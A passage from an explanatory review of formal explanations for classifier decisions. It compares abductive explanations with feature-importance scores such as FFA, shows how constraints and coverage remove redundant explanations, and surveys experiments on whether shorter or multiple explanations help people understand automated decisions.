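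A single AXp does give some information about the features outside it, though: changing only those features can't overturn the decision, however important they are. The decision for the applicant with six items holds with just the job and the payslip, whatever happens to the house. Scores give this kind of assurance only at their extremes, such as an FFA of 0 or a responsibility score of 1.

An applicant with only one route to approval loses nothing by seeing a single explanation, but can't tell from it that there are no other routes.

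### Is a count of explanations unbiased?

Cuartas Granada and colleagues describe FFA as an "unbiased" measure of the influence of the input features. It is unbiased in the sense that it uses every AXp, so the scores don't depend on which AXp a solver finds first or on how the features are named or ordered. But weighting every AXp equally is a choice, and it gives more weight to any route to the decision that has many versions, because each version counts as a separate AXp.

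For example, a lender might approve a loan if the applicant has either a good credit score or both a steady job and a verified contact address. An applicant who meets all three conditions has the AXps {credit} and {job, contact}, so each feature has an FFA of 0.5. Suppose the lender then replaces the contact field with nine fields, such as e-mail and mobile phone, and accepts any one of them. An applicant who satisfies everything now has ten AXps: {credit} and nine that pair the job with one contact field. The FFA of credit falls to 0.1 and that of the job rises to 0.9.

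If everyone who has one verified contact has them all, the lender's decisions are the same as before, and only the number of columns on the form has changed.

Suppose instead that the lender insists on all nine fields. There are then two AXps again, {credit} and one with ten features. The scores of credit and the job under the three designs are:

| Score | One contact field: credit, job | Any of nine is enough: credit, job | All nine needed: credit, job |
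|---|---|---|---|
| FFA | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Weighted FFA | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.45 | 0.5, 0.05 |
| Responsibility | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.1 |
| Logic-based Shapley | 0.67, 0.17 | 0.51, 0.41 | 0.91, 0.01 |

The first change to the form, which adds alternatives, affects FFA. It doesn't affect responsibility, because added alternatives never lengthen a feature's shortest explanation. Added requirements do lengthen it, so the second change affects responsibility but not FFA. Both changes affect weighted FFA and the Shapley score, though the Shapley score still ranks credit first. Each of the four scores changes under some kind of copying, and so does the length of an explanation, because it also depends on the number of columns.

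The job's score arguably should rise if the nine contacts are independent, so that an applicant may have any combination of them. An applicant with a job can then lose eight contacts and still get the loan. Qualifying through the job becomes more dependable, and credit is needed less often. If the nine contacts always go together, no applicant is better off. The definition of an AXp treats both situations alike because it lets every feature vary independently.

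Near-copies are common in data. *What makes you unique?* (2021) mentions e-mail addresses and mobile phone numbers, which correspond almost one to one in a set of transactions. The paper studies a different game, in which a Shapley score measures how much each variable helps to single out a person's record. In that game, an exact copy lowers the original's score because the two share the credit. For example, two independent variables that each carry one bit of information score 1 each. If the first is copied, it and its copy score 0.5 each, and the second still scores 1. In FFA, by contrast, the alternatives raise the score of their common partner.

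A related problem arises when one variable passes on information from another. *MinShap* (2026), a paper on choosing which variables to keep in a model, describes a chain in which the first variable affects the second, the second affects the third, and only the third directly affects the outcome. The first adds nothing once the third is known. Its Shapley value is still 1/3 out of a total of 3, because it is informative in the orders where it comes before the other two.

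*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a proposal that gives fully redundant features a score of 0 and leaves the other scores unchanged. This breaks symmetry, because two identical columns no longer get the same score.

For the lender, the simplest repair is to treat the nine contact fields as one player, which restores the original scores. Naudot and colleagues would allow this only if the grouped fields form a real unit of meaning or use, not just because the columns can be combined. Contact details easily meet that condition, but it is less obvious whether income and savings do.

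### Using constraints to discard redundant explanations

Another approach is to leave the features unchanged and remove the redundant explanations. This requires constraints, rules that specify which combinations of feature values can occur.

The first step is to test explanations only against possible instances. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) uses a classifier that decides which students to invite for interview based on whether they took each of four courses, L, K, P and A. It invites a student who took P and A but not L or K, and under the ordinary definition the only explanation is "took P, took A and didn't take L". But P is a prerequisite for A, so the explanation can leave out P. The paper proves that every explanation under the ordinary definition has a counterpart under the new one that is at least as general. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based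 Models and Explanations* (2025) also adds constraints to the definition.

This step shortens explanations, but it can also create superfluous ones. In Cooper and Amgoud's earlier example with 21 features, it raised the number of AXps from 1 to 184,757. The classifier uses only the last feature, which appears in just one of these AXps, so its FFA is about 0.000005. Each of the other twenty features appears in 92,378, so its FFA is almost exactly 0.5. The smallest explanation is the last feature alone, which is surely the better answer.

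However, looking for a smallest explanation doesn't always identify the feature the classifier uses. One of their sample constraints is that if it rains, the road is wet. Suppose a classifier outputs "no umbrella" whenever it isn't raining, and today there is no rain and the road is dry. "It isn't raining" is an explanation, and so is "the road is dry", because a dry road rules out rain. Both have one feature, so they tie for smallest, although the classifier uses only whether it is raining.

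Cooper and Amgoud break such ties by coverage, the set of possible instances to which an explanation applies. "It isn't raining" covers all days without rain, whether the road is dry or wet, while "the road is dry" covers only those with a dry road. They discard an explanation if another one covers all the same possible instances and more. Because they compare the sets themselves rather than their sizes, an explanation that covers few instances survives as long as no other explanation covers all of them.

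Their method has three stages:

1. Keep the sets of feature values that guarantee the decision on all possible instances and whose coverage no other such set strictly contains.
2. Among these, keep only the sets from which no feature can go without losing this property.
3. If several of the remaining sets cover exactly the same instances, keep one of them.

In the example with 21 features, the explanation that uses only the last feature covers every instance with a positive decision. An explanation that uses any ten of the other features covers only some of those instances, so all 184,756 superfluous explanations are removed. For the lender with nine contact fields that always go together, the nine explanations that include the job cover the same applicants, and the third stage keeps one of them. Computing FFA from the two remaining explanations again gives credit and the job 0.5 each. The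 choice of which contact field to keep is arbitrary, and the other eight get a score of 0.

Coverage can also rule out the smallest explanation. Suppose the possible instances are a list of real applicants and one of the features is an identity card number. Nobody else has the same number, so it guarantees the decision on its own and is always a smallest explanation, but it only identifies the applicant. Any explanation that also applies to somebody else covers more, so the method discards the card number even if the other explanation is longer.

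The dependencies have to hold without exception, though. If one possible applicant has a job and a verified e-mail address but no phone, and another has a job and a phone but no e-mail address, then neither explanation covers everyone the other does, and both remain. A few such exceptions could restore all nine explanations and an FFA of 0.9 for the job. Someone also has to know the constraints and write them down. Cooper and Amgoud leave learning them from data to future work.

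### The cost of comparing coverage

The extra comparison takes a lot of computation. Checking that a set guarantees the decision requires ruling out a counterexample among the possible instances, which is hard in general but often manageable for a SAT solver. Showing that no other explanation has larger coverage requires ruling out every rival, and each rival needs its own search for an instance where it fails. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this second check is $\Pi_2^p$-complete, so it is at the same level of difficulty as the $\Sigma_2^p$ problems, with the two quantifiers in the opposite order.

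Their algorithm starts with any explanation, looks for one with strictly larger coverage, and repeats the search from there. The number of searches is at most the number of features. Removing unnecessary features afterwards requires only a SAT solver, called at most twice per feature.

They also offer a faster version that checks explanations only against a dataset, so all three stages take polynomial time. With $n$ features and $m$ rows, the time to find one explanation grows in proportion to $m^2n^2$, compared with $mn^2$ for an ordinary dataset-based AXp. The extra factor of $m$ comes from comparing coverage, so finding an explanation on 10,000 rows can take up to 10,000 times as long.

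The version that takes less computation lacks a property that Cooper and Amgoud call coherence. Suppose a dataset yields two explanations: a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the explanations contradict each other. This can happen if the dataset contains no platypus, but not if the explanations hold for all possible instances. Of the 11 kinds of explanation Cooper and Amgoud compare, only the full three-stage version has all seven properties they consider desirable.

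Without constraints, the method removes nothing from a list of AXps. Any sequence of 13 moves is a possible word, so all eight explanations of the maze remain, and step 11 still has the highest FFA.

Coverage can still serve as a score in that case. Létoffé and colleagues propose scoring each feature by the share of all instances covered by at least one AXp that contains it. If each step of the maze has four possible directions, {13} covers a quarter of all paths, so step 13 scores 0.25. Step 11 scores 0.19, because a covered path must repeat that move and at least one of its five partners. The partners overlap in the paths they cover, and this score counts each path only once, so each extra partner adds less than the last. With nine interchangeable contact fields instead of one, and all features treated as independent yes/no features, the job's score rises from 0.25 to just under 0.5 but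 never overtakes credit, which stays at 0.5.

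## Do people understand shorter explanations better?

The usual argument for short explanations is that people can keep only a few things in mind, so they should understand an explanation with two features better than one with ten. This assumption still appeared in papers in late 2026.

*FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), for example, presents a method for finding changes that would reverse a diagnosis. It changes 2.37 features on average, which the paper describes as matching the "established cognitive bandwidth of clinical reasoning". Three rival methods change 12 to 62 features on average, and the paper calls them practically unusable. A doctor would probably struggle with 62 changes, but that doesn't show whether two are better than four. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a paper on explaining decisions with typical examples, cites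 Miller's limit of seven items, plus or minus two, and recommends experiments to find the equivalent limit for tabular data.

Miller's limit applies to the items a person holds in memory at once, and one item can contain a lot of information. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. An applicant who has the explanation in writing doesn't need to memorise it. So we can't use the limit to decide how many features an explanation should have.

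### How strongly people favour a single cause

Psychologists have studied the related question of whether people prefer explanations with fewer causes. In the first experiment in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007), students acted as doctors on an alien planet. An alien had sore "minttels" and purple spots. One syndrome caused both symptoms, while two other diseases caused one symptom each. When asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96 per cent of the students chose the single syndrome over the two diseases together.

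Choosing the syndrome could be good reasoning, because one disease is usually more likely than two. Of those who chose it, 39 per cent gave its likelihood as their reason. In the second experiment, 144 students therefore saw figures for how common each disease was. In one version, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had the syndrome, while 610 and 620 had the other two diseases, so having both of those was about ten times as likely as having the syndrome. More than a third of the students still chose the syndrome.

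The students' choices were consistent with a bias of about four to one towards the single cause. When the two diseases together were twice as likely as the syndrome, the students chose as if the syndrome were twice as likely. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain this, since 69 per cent correctly solved a separate problem about combining probabilities. In a later experiment, participants could overcome the preference when the probabilities left no doubt that the two-disease explanation was more likely.

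### What people count as simple

In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo (2017) tested whether people count all the causes in an explanation or only those it leaves unexplained. In one version of their experiment, two diseases together cause an alien's symptoms, and a third disease can cause both of those diseases. Participants could say that the third disease had caused the other two, or that the alien had developed those two independently. The first explanation has three causes and the second has two, but 83 per cent chose the first, which leaves one disease unexplained instead of two.

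In another version, the diseases form a single chain, so both explanations leave one disease unexplained. Close to half of participants (44 per cent) chose the longer explanation. Only 36 people took part in this experiment, but the same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 291 people, after allowing for how often the diseases occurred together.

The length of an AXp is the number of features in it, regardless of any links between them. Suppose a lender approves a loan because of the applicant's income and savings, which are both high because the applicant has a steady job. A reader may find it simpler to hear that the job led to the income and savings that secured the loan. But the AXp leaves out the job because income and savings are enough to guarantee the decision.

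The bias towards simpler explanations may not depend on the number of unexplained causes either. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* reports that the bias disappeared when the researchers worded the complex explanation more accessibly, or when participants had seen several similar cases, even though the number of causes stayed the same. The paper interprets this as a preference for explanations that are easier to process. If so, rewording a two-feature explanation could help as much as finding one with a single feature.

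The label "simplest" can also influence which explanation people choose. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, a set of experiments with 1,312 participants, the label biased choices beyond what the probabilities justified, although people resisted it better when the explanations were familiar and less mathematical. Seven other experiments, by Ori Friedman and colleagues, suggest that the preference for simplicity isn't specific to explanations. Jones reports in *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* that their 2,820 participants judged simple and complex ways of producing an outcome. The results point to a general liking for efficient methods, but people can like such a method without understanding it any better.

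### When people want more reasons

People often prefer fuller explanations. In one experiment, 235 Americans rated answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations of complicated things. They tended to give higher quality ratings to the answers they found more complex, with a correlation of 0.49.

Longer answers may also be better written, so a follow-up study with 90 people varied only the number of reasons. One of its six questions was why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy. Some participants read that ethnic minorities and rural families were exempt, others read that people were living longer and wealthy couples could pay the fines, and others read both explanations combined. For all six questions, the combined version scored higher than the average of its two parts, and 75 of the 90 participants gave higher average ratings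 to the combined versions.

Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, suggest that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. Across four studies, participants predicted how complex a satisfying explanation would be, wrote explanations and judged explanations by others. If the same is true of automated decisions, a single feature might satisfy someone who thinks of a loan approval as a simple check, but not someone who expects the lender to weigh their whole financial history.

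*Inside Ockham's Razor* notes that the studies in which people favour complex explanations typically use different tasks and materials from those in which they favour simple ones. One important difference is whether the explanations compete. The alien's doctor has to work out which diseases are present, so each extra disease is another chance to be wrong. The reasons for China's population growth can all be true, and each one makes the outcome seem more inevitable.

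### From causes to guarantees

All the AXps of a decision are true at once. For the approved loan, {credit} is no more likely to be correct than {age, purpose}, because both are certain. So the best argument for preferring fewer causes, that they are more probable, doesn't apply to AXps. The nearest equivalent to probability is coverage, but the number of features doesn't reliably measure coverage, as Cooper and Amgoud's explanations by sex and by pregnancy show.

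Readers may still favour simple explanations. Lombrozo found that people who committed to a simple but unlikely explanation then overestimated how common its cause was. An applicant who reads only {credit} might similarly overestimate how many approvals depend on the credit score, though none of these experiments showed this for AXps.

*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* is the closest match to AXps. In it, 544 adults each read a simple and a complex explanation. They preferred the simple one most strongly when choosing between one cause and two causes for two separate effects, as with the alien. The preference was only modest when the choice was between one cause and two that were sufficient together for a single effect. Choosing between {credit} and {age, purpose} is the second kind of choice, since there is one decision to explain.

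When each of the two causes was sufficient alone, people instead preferred the explanation that gave both. In the loan example, the applicant would be told that the credit score and the bank balance were each enough for approval. But {credit, bank} isn't an AXp, because either feature is enough without the other, so the ban on superfluous features seems to conflict with what people prefer in this case.

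### Speed, accuracy and satisfaction

All these experiments measured which explanation people liked or believed. To measure understanding, researchers have to test what people can do with an explanation.

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people song recommendations from a working prototype, along with explanations on paper that varied in soundness and completeness. Soundness is how truthfully an explanation describes the system. Some participants saw samples from the 100 decision trees the system used, while others saw a simplified tree with one feature. Completeness is how much of the system an explanation covers. The most complete version included a diagram of the whole process and all 15 listeners with similar tastes, while the least complete had no diagram and only five listeners.

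The researchers scored participants on their correct and incorrect statements about the system. Three of the top four scores came from the group with the soundest and most complete explanations, which the researchers had expected to overwhelm people. Most people with the medium version, which they had expected to work best, scored near the bottom. The three people who trusted their explanations least were all in the group with complete but oversimplified explanations.

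In these terms, an AXp is perfectly sound, but it is incomplete if the decision has other AXps. The group with sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst scores. This is a reason for caution about AXps, but we can't predict from it how people would do with them, because each group had only about four people and the sound explanations were also complicated, whereas an AXp can be a single feature.

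Lage and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on length itself. They recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed a practice test. Participants read rules that supposedly described an alien's tastes in food or its medical treatment, and used them to answer three kinds of question. They had to predict the system's recommendation, check a given recommendation, or say whether a change in the alien's situation would make a difference. The rules had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each line's outcome. Separate groups saw rules with extra concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that the rules used repeatedly. The estimated effects on the time taken for a correct answer were:

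| Change | Medical version | Food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each outcome | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Defining the concepts separately, not within the lines | +13.0 s | +7.9 s |
| Asking about a change, not for a prediction | +21.0 s | +13.7 s |

Going from 2 lines to 10 therefore added around ten seconds. (According to the paper's text, length had a statistically significant effect on time only in the food version, but its figures show this for the medical version.) People also rated longer rules as harder to use, by about 0.05 points per line on a five-point scale. Length had no significant effect on accuracy.

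Shorter rules were quicker and more pleasant to use, but people didn't understand them measurably better. Lage and colleagues think this is partly because they asked participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty showed up as extra time. The practice test had also removed the people who struggled most. The researchers cite an experiment with house prices in which longer explanations did make it harder for people to predict a model's output accurately.

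The rules in the experiment describe a whole system, while an AXp describes one decision, so the results apply best to simple checks, such as whether an AXp applies to another applicant. For that check, a reader compares the listed values one by one, and each extra feature should add a little time. The experiment stopped at ten lines, so it can't show how people would handle a smallest explanation for a handwritten digit, which has 253 pixels. People also took longer to answer questions about changes, which suggests that the kind of question matters more than a few extra lines.

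More recent experiments also separate liking an explanation from using it well. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) used automatic meeting schedules and measured an explanation's length by how many people's preferences it mentioned, which is close to counting the features in an AXp. One group compared explanations of length two and three, and another compared lengths two and four. Most people in both groups favoured the shorter explanation. The effect size was 0.28 for the smaller difference in length and about 0.6 for the larger one, where 0 means no effect. The hypothesis was that people would prefer shorter explanations and understand them better, but these figures measure only which explanation people favoured.

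*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) tested what people could do with an explanation by asking 32 participants to read about the data behind a property recommendation tool and then critique the tool. Participants found summaries more comfortable to read, but the best critiques came from people who got the full details in steps. These people reported about as much mental effort as those who read summaries. Showing all the details at once didn't consistently improve on a summary. With about eight people per group, these results are only suggestive, but they fit the finding by Kulesza and colleagues that fuller explanations can be worth the effort.

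Format can matter as much as length. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people took 1.9 times as long to decide when the important features were highlighted as when they had no explanation. They took 3.2 times as long with a bar chart of the features' importance, and 4.0 times as long with a written description. *Less or More* (2025), which tested brief explanations on very small devices, found that people acted faster on structured explanations than on unstructured ones. People were less satisfied when structured explanations were shown adaptively than when they were always shown. Neither result shows whether the extra time was spent on careful thought or slow reading.

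### Familiar and unfamiliar features

Counting features treats them all as equally easy to understand. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how easy each feature was to understand. The features came from two datasets, one about telephone customers who might switch companies and one about medical signs of smoking. Each feature got about 30 ratings on a five-point scale. The ratings weren't always predictable. For example, "hearing (right)" scored comparatively low, perhaps because of its units.

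They then trained two five-feature models on each dataset. One used the five most informative features, and the other used the five most understandable of the eight or nine most informative. On the medical data, the second model used age and weight instead of a liver enzyme and serum creatinine, and accuracy hardly changed. The researchers turned each model's SHAP scores into short texts that mentioned its features.

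Sixty people compared pairs of these texts and chose the one they understood better. They picked the version with more understandable features 185 times out of 300 for the telephone data and 200 out of 300 for the medical data. Adjusted for differences between participants, the estimated chances of choosing that version were 64.5 and 71.5 per cent. Another 59 people rated the texts separately on a scale from 10 to 50. Ratings of the two versions differed by only 1.03 and 0.08 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. Nobody had to answer questions about the content, so the choices show which text people thought they understood better.

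Both versions used five features, so the number of features can't account for the preference. The same idea could help to choose between AXps without changing the model. The search for a smallest explanation minimises the number of features, $\sum_i z_i$. One could instead give each feature a weight $w_i$ and minimise $\sum_i w_i z_i$ under the same conditions. If every weight is positive, removing a superfluous feature always lowers the total, so the set with the smallest total is still an AXp. For the approved loan, giving a lower weight to whichever feature applicants find easier to understand would break the tie between {credit} and {bank}.

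It is harder to decide how many familiar features are worth one unfamiliar feature. The average ratings for the telephone data ran from 3.52 to 4.52. If a feature's penalty is 6 minus its rating, the penalties run from 1.48 to 2.48, and one unfamiliar feature always has a lower penalty than two familiar ones combined. If the penalty is 5 minus the rating, the penalties run from 0.48 to 1.48, and two familiar features can have a lower total than one unfamiliar one. The ratings give no reason to prefer either formula, so researchers would have to test how well people understand shorter explanations with unfamiliar features compared with longer ones with familiar features.

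## Do people learn more from one explanation, from several, or from scores?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people learn more from a smallest AXp or from FFA. In the closest experiment, *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared several sufficient regions of a photograph with a heatmap, which gives every part of the photograph a score.

### Several regions of a photograph

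The experiment uses a neural network that names the object in a photograph, such as a goldfinch, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. Shitole and colleagues divide each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. Their "minimal sufficient explanation" is a set of patches that keeps the confidence at 90 per cent or more of its original value when everything else is blacked out or blurred. Removing any patch from the set would take the confidence below that level.

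Each of these regions resembles an AXp with patches as features, but is weaker. An AXp guarantees the decision whatever the other patches contain, whereas these regions only have to pass a test in which the other patches are filled with one kind of content.

There are too many combinations of patches to try them all, so the search keeps up to 15 promising sets at a time and adds patches to them one by one, preferring patches that a heatmap marks as important. For 80 per cent of the 50,000 photographs, it found a sufficient region of at most ten patches, about a fifth of the image.

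Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two regions per photograph if the regions may not overlap, and about five if they may share one patch. But in their own breakdown of the non-overlapping case, 79 per cent of photographs have only one region, so that average should be nearer 1.2. Separate routes to a decision may be less common in this network than the paper suggests.

Many of the regions found are near-copies of each other, so the method picks three that differ. After choosing one region, it repeatedly adds the region whose largest overlap with those already chosen is smallest. For the rejected maze path, a procedure like this could start with {13} and then add {8, 9} and {10, 11}, which have no steps in common. (The next section covers other ways to choose a varied selection.)

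The three regions become the top row of a "structured attention graph". Below each region are versions of it with one patch removed, along with the network's confidence in each. The graph continues downwards until the confidence falls below 40 per cent. A big drop in confidence between two levels means that the removed patch mattered in that combination.

### What the students could predict

Sixty engineering students took part, in three groups. One group used the graph, and the other two used heatmaps from established methods, one from Grad-CAM and the other from I-GOS. For each of ten photographs, the students saw two new versions with different parts covered and chose the one for which they expected the network to give its original answer a higher confidence score.

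The graph took longer to read, but students who had it got 8.6 out of 10 right on average, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS and 5.3 for Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 5, so the heatmaps barely helped. Students with the graph were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those with heatmaps were equally confident either way.

A further 40 students used cut-down versions. Half had the graph without the feature for clicking on an option to see which parts of the graph overlapped with it. The other half could click but saw only the three regions, without the rest of the graph. Both groups scored significantly lower than the students with the full version. Students who had the graph without clicking still scored higher than those with either heatmap. The paper doesn't report this comparison for the three regions alone, although they are the closest equivalent to a short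 list of AXps. A list on its own evidently doesn't give the full benefit, and whether it is better than a heatmap remains unknown.

The test also suited the graph, because the graph shows the network's confidence in many partly covered versions of a photograph and the questions were about two more such versions. All the participants were engineering students at one university, and the researchers were testing their own method.

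The heatmaps weren't FFA either, since both methods calculate them from the network's internal gradients. But people might have the same difficulty answering these questions with FFA, because it doesn't show which patches are sufficient together.

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021) reviews several years of work by the same team. In many of their studies, simple heatmaps raised people's trust in a network without helping them predict its output, and sometimes made their predictions worse.

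### How people use scores

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, studied how people use a score for each feature. They asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting which of two labels a model had given to an item, such as a wine described by five features. Some explanations showed signed scores as bars pointing towards one label or the other. Others showed only the size of the scores that supported the model's decision, with no direction.

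All the students with signed scores used them in the same way, roughly adding up the bars and choosing the label with the larger total. Students with unsigned scores used several strategies:

- Some looked at the features with the highest scores and recalled earlier cases with similar values.
- Some guessed from experience which label each feature favoured, and then added up the scores.
- Some looked for patterns in the scores alone and ignored the feature values, which is a mistake because a feature's importance depends on its value.
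- Some got confused and stopped using the scores.

The researchers then collected predictions from 335 people online and worked out which strategy best fitted each person's answers. They set aside the roughly 14 per cent who seemed to answer at random. Among the rest, everyone who saw signed scores fitted the adding strategy. With unsigned scores, 37 to 39 per cent fitted the strategy of guessing directions and adding, which was also the most accurate, and 22 to 35 per cent fitted a strategy that does not use the scores.

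FFA is unsigned too, so its readers may be similarly divided. However, the task gave signed scores an advantage they wouldn't have in a letter to a loan applicant. The participants had to work out the decision, which the total of the signed scores nearly reveals, whereas an applicant already knows it.

The trials without scores give better evidence of learning. People who had trained with either kind of score generally did better in those trials than people who had never seen scores, although the details varied between data sets.

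### Correct explanations that don't help

The main argument for formal explanations is that they are correct. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much correctness helps people predict a system's decisions. They showed 200 people jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve contained either a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A coloured highlight marked the part of the curve that the AI had supposedly used.

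One group saw the highlight in the right place, apart from some added noise. For the others, the researchers shifted it so that it only partly overlapped the real peak or valley. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback and then classified 20 more without it.

| Overlap with the real feature | Average accuracy | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
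| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy was significantly lower at 55 and 70 per cent overlap than at 100 per cent, but the comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. With correct highlights, people tended to do either very well or little better than chance. Only 23 of the 51 reached 80 per cent accuracy, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 55 per cent overlap, where accuracy was close to chance, 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

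Correctness therefore seems necessary for this task but not sufficient. One likely reason is that the highlight showed people where to look but not what to look for. An AXp such as {credit} and an FFA score have a similar gap, because both leave out the lender's threshold of 700.

### Explanations as help with a decision

Other experiments have tested whether explanations improve people's own decisions. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports an early one, in which scores for each feature helped only marginally and in some cases led to worse decisions.

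*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared more formats. In the study, 288 people accepted or rejected eight loan requests, after eight practice requests with feedback. One group had no AI assistance, and another saw only the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy. Each of the other four groups saw this information and one type of explanation: SHAP scores, a rule from Anchors, three counterfactuals or three similar past cases. The rule is the closest to an AXp, though it only has to hold in 95 per cent of cases.

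None of the explanations improved accuracy by the standard the researchers had set in advance, a p-value below 0.01. Counterfactuals came closest, at 0.015, followed by SHAP scores at 0.035. The rules and the similar cases had no comparable effect. A later, unplanned analysis suggests that counterfactuals did help, apparently by making people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. Yet people rated counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP scores, so the format people find easier isn't necessarily the one that helps them more.

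These results are weak evidence of how well people understood the AI. The correct answer was each loan's recorded outcome, and the AI was right about five of the eight requests. Someone who could predict the AI perfectly and always followed it would have got three wrong.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested both skills with house prices. Their 236 participants saw importance scores, a single counterfactual, a counterfactual with a range of values for each feature, or no explanation. When participants could see the AI's prediction while estimating prices, only those given ranges did significantly better than those given no explanation. When they had to guess the AI's prediction with no help on the screen, no group did better than any other.

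The differences between the three kinds of explanation weren't statistically significant, so the paper goes too far when it says that its results "clearly show the superiority" of ranges over the other formats. Ranges are still worth testing in AXps, because "a credit score above 700 was enough" applies to many more people than "a credit score of 750 was enough" and includes the threshold that {credit} leaves out.

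### One counterfactual or twenty-three

In the doctoral thesis *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, Bove (2023) tested whether several explanations of the same kind are better than one. The 109 participants, none of them experts in AI or finance, read about a graphic designer whose loan application an AI system had turned down. One group saw a single counterfactual. A second saw 23 counterfactuals, each changing at most two features. A third saw the same 23, with tools for sorting and comparing them and a rating of how feasible each change was.

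People who saw one counterfactual answered an average of 4.16 of the seven questions correctly. The average was 5.14 for those who saw 23 and 5.0 for those who also had the tools. Both improvements were statistically significant. All seven questions were about a counterfactual that every group had seen, so the extra counterfactuals didn't supply the answers. They probably helped people understand what kind of information a counterfactual gives.

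The published version, *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (Bove, Lesot and colleagues, 2023), reports in its abstract that several counterfactuals also made people more satisfied. In the thesis, this improvement is significant only for the group with the comparison tools.

In the written answers, fewer people with longer lists added reasons of their own, but some wrongly combined separate suggestions. Of the 35 people who saw one counterfactual, 21 added reasons, such as that the designer should open a savings account, compared with 15 and 11 people in the other two groups. But eight people with the plain list and seven with the tools thought that changes from different counterfactuals belonged together. One combined three separate suggestions by recommending borrowing less, finding a new job and waiting ten years. Seventeen people in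 each of these groups also complained about complexity, compared with nine who saw one counterfactual.

The refused applicant from the first loan example could make the same mistake. If told that the CXps are {purpose}, {credit} and {bank}, this person might try to change all three, when changing one could be enough. An approved applicant who reads {credit} and {bank} might think that both were needed. A list should therefore state that each item is enough by itself. Keeping the list short might also help, but Bove didn't test any number between one and 23.

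### What each format lets a careful reader work out

A format can fail because it leaves out the information or because people can't use what is there. For the approved loan, we can count how much information each format contains.

There are 15 non-empty groups of the four features. In three of them, changing only the features in the group could lead to a refusal. These three groups each contain credit, bank and at least one of age and purpose. Changing only the features in any of the other 12 groups cannot lead to a refusal.

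Someone who sees only {credit} knows that the loan is safe as long as the credit score stays the same, which settles seven questions. They can settle an eighth by inferring that changing everything could lead to a refusal, because otherwise even the credit score would be unnecessary.

The FFA of each feature is 1/3. If the FFAs of the changed features add up to less than 1, at least one AXp contains none of them, so the decision can't change. Exact FFA can therefore offer some assurance even when no score is 0 or 1. Here it answers all ten questions about changing one or two features and the question about changing everything, but not the four about changing three. Any three scores add up to 1, yet changing age, credit and bank could lead to a refusal, while changing age, purpose and credit could not.

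| What the reader sees | Questions settled, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| {age, purpose} | 6 |
| {credit} | 8 |
| Exact FFA | 11 |
| Any two of the AXps | 12 |
| All three AXps | 15 |

FFA beats any single AXp here, but this isn't always so. In the earlier example with 20 pairs of features, every feature has an FFA of 0.5, so the total reaches 1 as soon as two features change. The scores settle only 41 questions, namely the 40 about changing one feature and the one about changing everything. A single smallest AXp settles more than two million. (There are about a trillion questions in all, so neither gets far.)

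These counts are for a reader who draws every valid conclusion. Few people would work out that they should add up FFAs and compare the total with 1. The rule for an AXp is simpler: the decision will not change if the listed features stay the same.

### The missing experiment

Cuartas Granada and colleagues pose the choice between a smallest explanation and FFA, but their experiments measure how well the computation scales, not what people learn. To settle the matter, researchers could randomly assign people to see one of the following, always along with the decision:

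- no explanation
- a smallest AXp
- a longer AXp
- two AXps that differ as much as possible
- all the AXps
- a bar chart of exact FFA
- the bar chart and a smallest AXp together.

The longer AXp is there to separate the effect of seeing the smallest explanation from the effect of seeing only one. The classifier should have few enough features for an exact list of AXps, and its subject should be invented so that people can't rely on what they already believe about loans. Some decisions should resemble the approved loan, with a few separate routes. Others should resemble the maze, where FFA and the smallest explanation point to different features, or the example with pairs, where all the features have the same FFA.

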